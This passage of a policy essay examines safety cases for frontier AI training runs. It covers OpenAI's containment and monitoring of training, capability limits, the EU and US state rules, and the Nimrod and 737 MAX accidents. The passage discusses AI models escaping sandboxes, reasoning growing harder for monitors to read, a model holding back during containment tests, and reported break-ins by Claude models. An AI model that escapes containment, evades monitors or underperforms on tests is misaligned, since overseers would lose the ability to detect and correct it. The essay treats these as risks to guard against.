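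Adding layers helps less than one might expect, because a more capable model can weaken several of them at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model escapes its sandbox during a run and a 5% chance that the monitors miss it. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. If the model is more capable than expected and the chances rise to 5% and 50%, the risk becomes 1 in 40, which is 50 times as high, although neither safeguard has changed.

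A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning shows what the model is doing, and training can change whether it does. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three former members of OpenAI's safety staff, warn in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October letter to the company's oversight bodies, that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Korbak had investigated why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's new monitors also use activation classifiers, which examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. These may depend less on what the model writes, but a classifier that works on one model still has to be checked on the next.

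Slow response is another weak point. If an alert takes 30 minutes to arrive and staff have another 30 minutes to acknowledge it, a run can continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble. A more capable model can do more in that hour, so the developer might need to shorten the deadline as its models improve, or block some actions automatically.

A case based on training conditions shows little about whether the model will be safe outside the sandbox, so the developer needs new evidence before its own staff use the model. Even a perfectly contained run can produce a model that the developer has no safe way to use. The three technical subjects also don't include theft of the weights as a separate hazard, although better security for research systems should make theft harder.

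A developer could make this kind of case more reliable by repeating the containment tests during the run. OpenAI's rule applies to continuing a run as well as starting one, so it could repeat them when deciding whether to continue. Staff could let a saved copy of the new model attack a duplicate of the sandbox under tighter isolation. If the copy found a weakness that the previous model had missed, the plan to halt runs would apply. The copy might hold back, so a clean result would still be weaker evidence of containment than physically removing a connection.

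### Whether the process has changed any run

As of early December 2026, no use of the veto was publicly known. The reviewers might be lenient, the safety cases might be good, or research teams might change plans they expect reviewers to reject. In the last case, the veto would be working without being used.

OpenAI has changed its training runs, but the known changes seem to have come from decisions outside the new review process. The August pause came before the guidelines, and the September halt was a response to an incident. Training resumed on 1 October, three days after OpenAI published the guidelines. KSL describes extra safeguards and a campaign to find vulnerabilities, but mentions no dissent report or review of a safety case. OpenAI may have done both privately. It is also unclear whether the resumed training included the large run OpenAI had held back in August.

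Around the same time, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. This is evidence that OpenAI will act on an unwelcome test result. But the decision was about release and came after training, so it doesn't show that anyone would stop a training run based on a safety case.

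Outsiders had already doubted the August pause. In comments that 刘 collected, some people asked how anyone outside OpenAI could check that it had secured its systems. Others suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that was going badly. Altman had said that the pause would affect later releases and that a new model would still arrive soon, so the company could look careful without delaying its next product. But a developer that uses a fifth more computing power for monitoring is making a real sacrifice, if its estimate is right.

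The guidelines only partly answer these doubts. OpenAI promises to publish its findings and the changes it makes after investigating a serious incident, and to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. It makes no such promise about the safety cases. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it has disclosed some unwelcome information. It could make the cases easier to check without publishing sensitive details. Before each run, it could give auditors a hash of the safety case and the dissent report, and afterwards publish how many runs the reviewers had approved, changed or stopped.

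### Robinson's criticism and the dismissals

Five days after OpenAI published the guidelines, David Robinson announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned. He had led transparency work on the company's safety team and written the safety reports for 12 launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture, not a missing rule. He said staff worked hard and tried to make good choices, but had too little time to be careful as the company hurried from one launch to the next.

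Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for finding problems in use and then improving the safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

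OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are sensible, but they mostly address missing safeguards, and Robinson's complaint was about the pace at which people have to use them. A dissent report written in an afternoon, the day before an expensive run, would comply with the guidelines but accomplish very little.

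His argument is less convincing as a case against all trial and error. Some failures appear only when people use a model, as happened with OpenAI's earlier model for long tasks, and planning would not have revealed them all. A developer can still choose where to run its trials. OpenAI's smaller runs in August were also trial and error, but a mistake there should have done less damage than one in its largest run or in a public release.

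OpenAI raised a related worry about dissent when it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at about the time it published the guidelines. Wang had helped lead its safety cases programme, and Balesni was the first author of the 2024 paper on safety cases for scheming. OpenAI accused them of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company later defended the decision by citing a "breach of trust".

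Korbak and colleagues deny leaking to the press and say they worked with outside experts as their jobs required. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email through access she had asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes. Outsiders can't settle this dispute. But even if OpenAI was right about the misconduct, its remaining employees may have become more cautious about disagreeing, and the dissent report depends on somebody being willing to disagree in writing. Explaining how staff may work with outside safety organisations, as requested in the letter, would be a fairly easy way for the company to reduce that caution.

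The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They feared that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. METR and Redwood Research announced their findings about OpenAI's systems on 22 October, after the dismissals. The timing is mildly reassuring, although they may have done much of the work earlier.

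### Shared limits on capability

A safety case for a training run does not settle how capable a model anyone should build. OpenAI took up this question in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

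*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes two principles. One is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which would rise as confidence in safety grew and as people became more capable. The other is that a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, which the dismissed researchers thought was getting worse.

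Anthropic's 2023 policy also required safeguards before the next level of ability, but Anthropic dropped that promise in 2026, partly because its competitors had not made the same one. OpenAI likewise argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and says its own pause hurt its competitive position. A shared rule would remove that disadvantage if the other developers accepted and followed it.

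To apply the rule, developers would need a common measure of ability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, and has published how its own models' perplexity has changed over time. Perplexity is calculated from the loss *L*, a model's average error in predicting text:

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions. In the earlier scaling law example, the loss fell from 2.3 to 1.9 to 1.7 as computing power rose from 1 unit to 100 to 10,000. The perplexity would fall from about 10 to 6.7 to 5.5.

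Developers can forecast this measure, which is its great advantage. If the next threshold were a perplexity of 5.5, the developer in the example would know before pretraining that a run of 10,000 units would reach it. The developer could then prepare its safeguards in advance, and outsiders could ask to see the forecast. Developers would have much less warning of a threshold defined by success at cyberattacks, because nobody can predict such skills nearly as well.

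The averaging that makes perplexity predictable also makes it a poor guide to particular dangers. Two models with equal perplexity may differ greatly in their ability to break into computer systems, especially if one has had much more reinforcement learning. That training can make a model a better agent without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone would encourage developers to shift effort to reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI's September guidelines treat as dangerous. The other tests would have to detect the dangerous abilities that perplexity misses.

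Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing one company's models, because developers divide text into pieces of different lengths, and longer pieces are harder to predict. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.9 per piece with four characters in each piece, and another has a loss of 2.3 with five characters. The first has a lower perplexity per piece (6.7 against 10), but the second is the better predictor because its loss per character is 0.46, compared with 0.475 for the first. Developers would have to agree on the unit of text and on test texts that none of them had used in training.

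OpenAI has not specified the exact threshold for the first check or what a developer would have to do to pass it. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) accurately describes the plan as requiring safeguards before each step up, but a developer can't prepare evidence for a standard that doesn't exist yet. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) is harsher in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

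Downes is right that the proposal sets no fixed limit, since a developer can always go further by showing better safeguards. Aircraft makers face no fixed limit on size either, but they must show that each new aircraft is safe. A conditional limit can still stop a developer if it is possible to fail the test, so the value of this one depends almost entirely on details that OpenAI and its competitors have not yet agreed on.

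## What AI laws and codes require at each stage

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits specifies neither a standard nor a deadline. The European Union and three US states already set deadlines for every large developer. Most of these deadlines are for publishing a general policy or reporting on a finished model.

### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic adopted capability thresholds on its own in 2023. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

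The companies chose their own thresholds and could change them without permission. A company that broke its promise risked only its reputation. Later laws kept the practice of publishing a framework and added deadlines, reporting to government and fines.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Developers can meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice. The duties began on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties began.

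A model falls under these rules by default once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 52(1) of the Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that level, or after it becomes known that it will. The chapter (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires the developer to approve a safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. The developer must give the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days of approving it.

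The framework has to cover several things that a developer might prefer to leave open:

- risk tiers, defined by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached
- the safeguards the developer would need at each tier, in outline
- an estimate, with reasons, of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached
- the trigger points at which it will run quick tests during development, for example after a given amount of time or training compute

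Developers can change the framework, and they must update it when it goes out of date. Each new version needs a number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why it changed. Developers must also reassess the framework every 12 months after a release, or sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate or that they aren't following it.

### An imaginary model under the Code

Suppose a new developer plans a 100-day pretraining run of 5 × 10^26 operations at a constant speed. It has no earlier model, so it has to write its first framework. If it uses all the time the rules allow, its calendar might look like this.

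| Date | Event | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Managers approve the run | Notify the Commission by 18 January |
| 18 January | The developer notifies the Commission | Approve the framework by 15 February and send it to the AI Office by 22 February |
| 1 March to 8 June | Pretraining | Run quick tests at the trigger points |
| June to August | Reinforcement learning and first internal use | Continue the quick tests and add safeguards if the results call for them |
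| 6 September | Final testing begins | Complete a full risk assessment, normally with outside evaluators |
| 4 October | Release | Give the AI Office a Model Report |
| February 2028 | New tools make the model a much better agent | Reassess the risk and update the report before releasing the tools |
| 4 April 2028 | Six months after release | Send the AI Office an updated report |

The framework is ready before training only because the managers approved the run eight weeks before it started. If they had approved it on 15 February and still started on 1 March, the framework would not have been due until 29 March. By then the run would have used 1.4 × 10^26 operations, 14 times the level that brings a model under the rules. Established developers should already have a framework from earlier models.

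The quick tests during training don't have to meet the Code's quality standards for evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability that proper elicitation would have revealed. For the final tests, testers have to put at least as much effort into elicitation as the attackers the developer is worried about would, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also calls for open-ended testing, so a developer can decide on some tests early and still look for unexpected behaviour.

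Suppose the framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the September tests show that the model has reached the top one. The developer must now add a fourth tier, already knowing the model's scores. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required adding that tier before training. But the developer did have to outline its third-tier safeguards in February. If it weakens them in September, the AI Office will have both versions and the developer's stated reasons for the change.

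The estimate of when models will reach new tiers can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it need not refer to a particular training run. For a developer planning one large run, though, the estimate is close to a forecast for that model. Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low, and the Code sets no penalty for an inaccurate one. But the Code requires developers to act if they can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. A developer that predicted its model would reach the third tier in autumn would find it hard to justify having no safeguards ready.

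The Model Report is the closest thing to a safety case in any of these rules. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests and later improvements in ability. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, much as dynamic safety cases link claims to indicators. The evidence includes test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge some of the model's behaviour for themselves.

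The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release. If it believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest, until 25 October in this example. The interim report already contains the justification, but the detailed test results could arrive three weeks after release. The public sees only a summary of the report, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

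The developer can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment. It must still update the report whenever something seriously undermines the justification. After a serious incident, it has between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

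### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, copy much of its text.

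| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it yearly | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Publish a report by the time of release | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Probably from 1 January 2027 |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with reasons | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
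| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| File a disclosure statement | No | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

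California's incident rules took effect with the rest of its law in January 2026. New York's incident rules and the Illinois law take effect in January 2027. The Illinois framework and audit requirements start a year later, but the law sets no later date for release reports or incident reports, so these presumably start in 2027. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

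In the framework, a developer must describe its capability thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of internal use. The developer chooses the content, but the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. The threat of a fine makes an early commitment binding until the developer changes it, but also gives the developer a reason to promise little. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, whereas California and Illinois require it to describe only how it "approaches" them. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, so bad publicity may be the greater deterrent.

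None of the laws stops a developer from loosening a threshold after seeing the test results. If the imaginary developer did so on 20 September, two weeks before release, the state laws would give it until 20 October, 16 days after release, to publish the new framework and its reasons. Under the EU Code, the AI Office would have the new version by 27 September. Anthropic published its May 2025 change to the security standard before releasing Claude Opus 4, so a 30-day deadline would not have made it publish sooner.

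The state laws are stricter than the EU rules on internal use. Under the state laws, a developer that uses a model only internally for a year must regularly summarise any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risks. In the EU, it would have to keep assessing the model, but the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market.

The states require developers to report fewer kinds of incidents than the EU does. The state definition covers catastrophic harm, deaths and injuries from theft of the model's weights or loss of control, and cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. When Claude models broke into outside systems in 2026, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and no deaths or injuries are known, so the break-ins probably fell outside that definition. The EU Code, by contrast, sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious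 cybersecurity breach.

Illinois has the only US AI law that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). The auditor gets the unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and receives the same fee whatever it finds. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor would be the outside reader that most preregistration in science lacks. It checks whether the developer complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, but does not have to decide whether the model is safe.

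### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

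These deadlines are not tied to any training run or release. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), a comment from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the companies' commitment with the White House as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions open. An auditor hired in December could review a safety case before the next large run, but only if the company had written one.

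### Does any rule require an argument before training?

These laws and agreements require a general policy, which may or may not exist before training begins, and then a report on the finished model. None of them requires a developer to submit an argument about a particular model before training it.

New York and Illinois bar a large developer from even "developing" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement works as a registration. It lists names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and contains no safety information. New York's regulator could require more without a new law, because it may add reporting requirements that it thinks would help safety and transparency.

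The EU Code comes closer in substance to requiring a safety case before training. Developers may continue development, as well as release a model, only if they judge the risks acceptable, which could stop a training run. However, the Code requires a full assessment only before release, and the developer explains its decision to proceed in the Model Report. A developer could therefore judge that training was safe and write down its reasons months later, when it already knew that nothing had gone wrong.

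OpenAI's September guidelines go further than any of these rules because they call for a written case before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before training began. But the protocol was a plan for managing risk, and a developer could have written it without arguing that the model would be safe.

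### The case against earlier duties

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on California's SB 53, describes the main reason for caution, an "evidence dilemma". Like the International AI Safety Report, it warns against both entrenching bad rules and acting too late. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules later. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks what they say.

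Singer and colleagues think much depends on choices California has yet to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents. They also want the state to build its capacity for evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of the contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports.

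The worry about entrenchment is strongest for rules that specify tests or thresholds, since these go out of date, and weaker for a rule that sets only a filing deadline. If developers had to file an argument before each large training run, but could write it in their own words and amend it later, a bad early idea would not bind anyone for long. The filings would also produce the kind of evidence Singer and colleagues want, because officials could compare what developers expected with the results.

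A developer also has to know before training that the rule will apply to it. This is fairly easy with a compute threshold, because companies plan large runs in advance. A threshold based on capabilities would fit the danger better, but it would be much harder to predict whether a model would meet it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider how early a developer could tell that it was covered.

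Reviewing safety cases also requires staff. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. If 200 developers each filed one pre-training case a year, and each case occupied four reviewers for a month, the work would need about 67 full-time staff. The same experts wanted the Commission's whole AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. A higher threshold would reduce the workload, as would requiring a case only when a developer expects a model to reach a new risk tier.

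Publishing a pre-training case in full could help competitors and thieves, because it would reveal a company's plans and perhaps its weaknesses. But regulators already receive confidential documents of this kind. EU developers must describe how they intend to develop a model over the six months after its report, and the Code treats such plans as subject to change. A regulator could receive the pre-training case on the same terms and keep it until the finished model's report arrived.

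## The Nimrod and Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Aviation authorities have reviewed safety arguments for decades, and some of those arguments have been badly wrong. Engineers wrote the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, more than 30 years after it entered service, and misjudged a fire hazard that later killed 14 people. Boeing analysed flight-control software for its 737 MAX airliner during development, then made the software more powerful without redoing the analysis. The software played a critical part in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

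### The fire on Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he said the crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because it was in a part of the fuselage that they couldn't reach and that no automatic extinguisher covered.

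The inquiry's summary, which Parallel Project Training republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, concludes that fuel probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The danger had built up over 20 years. The manufacturer fitted the original hot-air duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace extended the system in about 1979. In about 1989, British Aerospace permanently modified the aircraft for air-to-air refuelling, which introduced the risk of an overflow.

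There had been warnings. In a speech that the Judiciary of England and Wales published as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that people had come to regard fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s as normal. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod while the safety case was still unfinished, so its writers could have used the incident as evidence.

### A safety case for a trusted aircraft

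Military regulations began to require safety cases in September 2002. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturer, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and the MOD team carried out the third, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser.

The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, and Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that it was "safe anyway". The safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.

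One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct. BAE Systems had identified the hazard but had not properly assessed it. When the MOD team rated the outstanding risks, it wrongly classed this one as "Tolerable". The team had put a fairly junior person in charge and had not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

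The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were evidence of its safety, but weaker evidence than people assumed. Well over half of that time came before the 1989 modification, so it provided no evidence about the danger of an overflow. If a hypothetical fleet made 30,000 flights without a catastrophic fire, and every flight carried the same risk, engineers could be 95% confident that the risk was below about 1 in 10,000 per flight. But if only 3,000 of those flights involved refuelling in the air, the upper limit for such flights would be about 1 in 1,000. An AI company that cites the good record of its earlier models has the same problem if the new model has tools or abilities that the earlier ones lacked.

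### Paper safety

"Paper safety" is a common name for producing documents that satisfy a requirement but do nothing to make the system safer. The consultancy Risktec uses the term in the title of its account of the inquiry, *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool", in a passage quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025).

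Paper safety differs slightly from the motivated reasoning that Greenblatt expects from AI companies. Motivated reasoning at least involves examining the evidence, but several of the people responsible for the Nimrod hardly looked at it, and a better argument would not have helped a reviewer who never opened the report.

Other safety cases have had this problem too. Sujan (2016) reviews safety cases in six UK industries and notes the criticism that they have sometimes encouraged a "tick-box" approach and made safety management worse. The review suggests that healthcare organisations should use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than as a regulatory tool for demonstrating that risks are acceptable.

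Haddon-Cave reached a similar view. He recommended that the military bring its safety cases in-house, make them more focused and proportionate, and rename them "Risk Cases", because they should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety". Clymer and colleagues use "risk case" for a separate document that argues against the developer's safety case, but Haddon-Cave meant a better version of the safety case. The new name did not last in British military flying. The Military Aviation Authority still calls the documents safety cases, though its manual has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

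*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* treats the Nimrod accident as evidence that safety cases are valuable, because Haddon-Cave found that a careful one would have prevented it. The view that the Nimrod would have been no worse off without a safety case also has some merit, since the careless one gave people false confidence and used up money and attention. But preparing it was also the best opportunity anyone had to find a danger that had been there for years.

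### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX was the latest version of an airliner that regulators first approved in 1967. It had larger engines than the previous version, in a different position, and these made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing's answer was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked as follows:

1. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
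2. If the angle was too high, the software moved the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail, without any command from the pilots.
3. The stabilizer pushed the nose down.
4. The pilots could reverse the movement with electric switches, but MCAS could activate again if the sensor still showed a high angle. To stop it completely, they had to cut the electrical power that moved the stabilizer.

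The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. If that sensor was faulty, MCAS could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally. It did so more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019.

Two official inquiries explain how the design won approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel set up by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in 2019. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in 2020. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report in much harsher language than the panel's, but the two reports largely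 agree about MCAS.

### The change after the safety analysis

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Boeing analysed the effects of failures using Revision C of the software's requirements, which covered only high speeds. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let the software move the stabilizer further at low speed. The panel's chairman described the result as a "much more aggressive system".

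The low-speed values went into Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E in March 2017. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version after Revision C. Boeing had almost a year to update the analysis but decided this was unnecessary because it regarded high speed as the critical case.

Several of Boeing's other assumptions were also doubtful, and the two inquiries show when somebody could have noticed.

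| Assumption | Reason to doubt it | When it was available |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots would respond correctly within four seconds | A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator | 2012 |
| MCAS was not new, because a military tanker already used it | The airliner's version differed in important ways | During design |
| One sensor was enough | A Boeing employee asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS | 2015 |
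| High speed was the critical case | Boeing increased the software's authority at low speed | March 2016 |
| Repeated activations were no worse than one, because pilots would correct each of them | A Boeing employee doubted that pilots could respond to repeated activations | 2016 |

The four seconds came from FAA guidance that allowed one second to notice a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who took ten seconds would face more than twice as much movement. The panel found no studies to support the guidance. The three-second figure went back to at least the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The guidance was also written for test pilots, who know which fault is coming.

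Boeing's test pilot had described the ten-second result as "catastrophic". The rules did not require Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA to tell the agency about it. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, four of these employees knew about the result, and there is no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

Boeing had also studied what would happen if the angle-of-attack sensors failed, but only in the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It had already rated that case catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not make the rating worse, and Boeing did not update the study. But MCAS had made false readings from a single sensor dangerous, and that failure is much more common. Suppose each sensor gives false readings on 1 flight in 100,000. A disaster that requires two such failures, independent of each other,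 would happen about once in 10 billion flights, whereas one that requires only a failure of the sensor MCAS is using would happen about once in 100,000.

Another calculation may have understated the risk. Boeing had classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing included a factor of 1 in 1,000 for the chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, which allowed the failure itself to have a probability of up to 1 in 10,000. The panel thought the 1 in 1,000 factor was meant for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this kind of calculation.

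### What the regulator knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed but did not understand how it had changed. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing spread the technical description across several documents and did not update some of them, including the preliminary safety assessment, when it extended MCAS to low speeds.

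The FAA received Boeing's hazard analysis only when it was about to authorise certification flight tests, which was too late to influence the design. It received a summary, and the important assumptions were only in Boeing's internal papers. In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

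The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in the organisation that certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated that too. The panel believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

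### How the two failures compare

On the Nimrod, people began with a conclusion and wrote a safety case to confirm it. The aircraft was old and had a long record, and finding a serious fault would have meant expensive changes to a fleet already in use. On the 737 MAX, Boeing's engineers reached a conclusion about one version of the software and then applied it to another. Writing an AI safety case after evaluating the trained model is more likely to cause the first failure, while writing it before training makes the second possible.

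The two failures were also similar. Boeing reused parts of its analysis from the previous 737, along with assumptions about how pilots would respond, and its confidence in that aircraft and in the military tanker had much the same effect as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying. The panel also got the impression that Boeing used its hazard reports to record a design it had already chosen, when they should have helped to shape it. Even an analysis done early in a project can come too late to inform the decision it was meant for.

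### Would an earlier case have saved the Nimrod?

If engineers had started a safety case before they fitted the duct in 1969, in line with later MOD guidance, they could have moved or protected it while that was still cheap. Nobody could have cited 30 years of flying as evidence that the aircraft was safe.

But a safety case written in 1969 would probably not have covered refuelling in the air, which became a permanent feature 20 years later. Engineers would have had to reopen the case for the 1979 and 1989 modifications. Otherwise, the early analysis would no longer have matched the aircraft, as later happened with the 737 MAX.

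The late safety case could also have prevented the accident. Its writers had listed the right hazard, and XV230 did not catch fire until the year after they finished. After a competent assessment in 2004, the MOD could still have dealt with the danger or stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air. Starting in 1969 would have made the accident less likely, mainly because the fault would have been cheaper to fix then.

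### Would a later case have caught MCAS?

If Boeing had waited until after the flight tests, it would at least have analysed the right version of the software. Someone starting afresh might have noticed that MCAS now had more authority, could activate repeatedly and depended on one sensor. The panel criticised Boeing for never assessing MCAS as a complete function, and a single late analysis would have been a natural time to do that.

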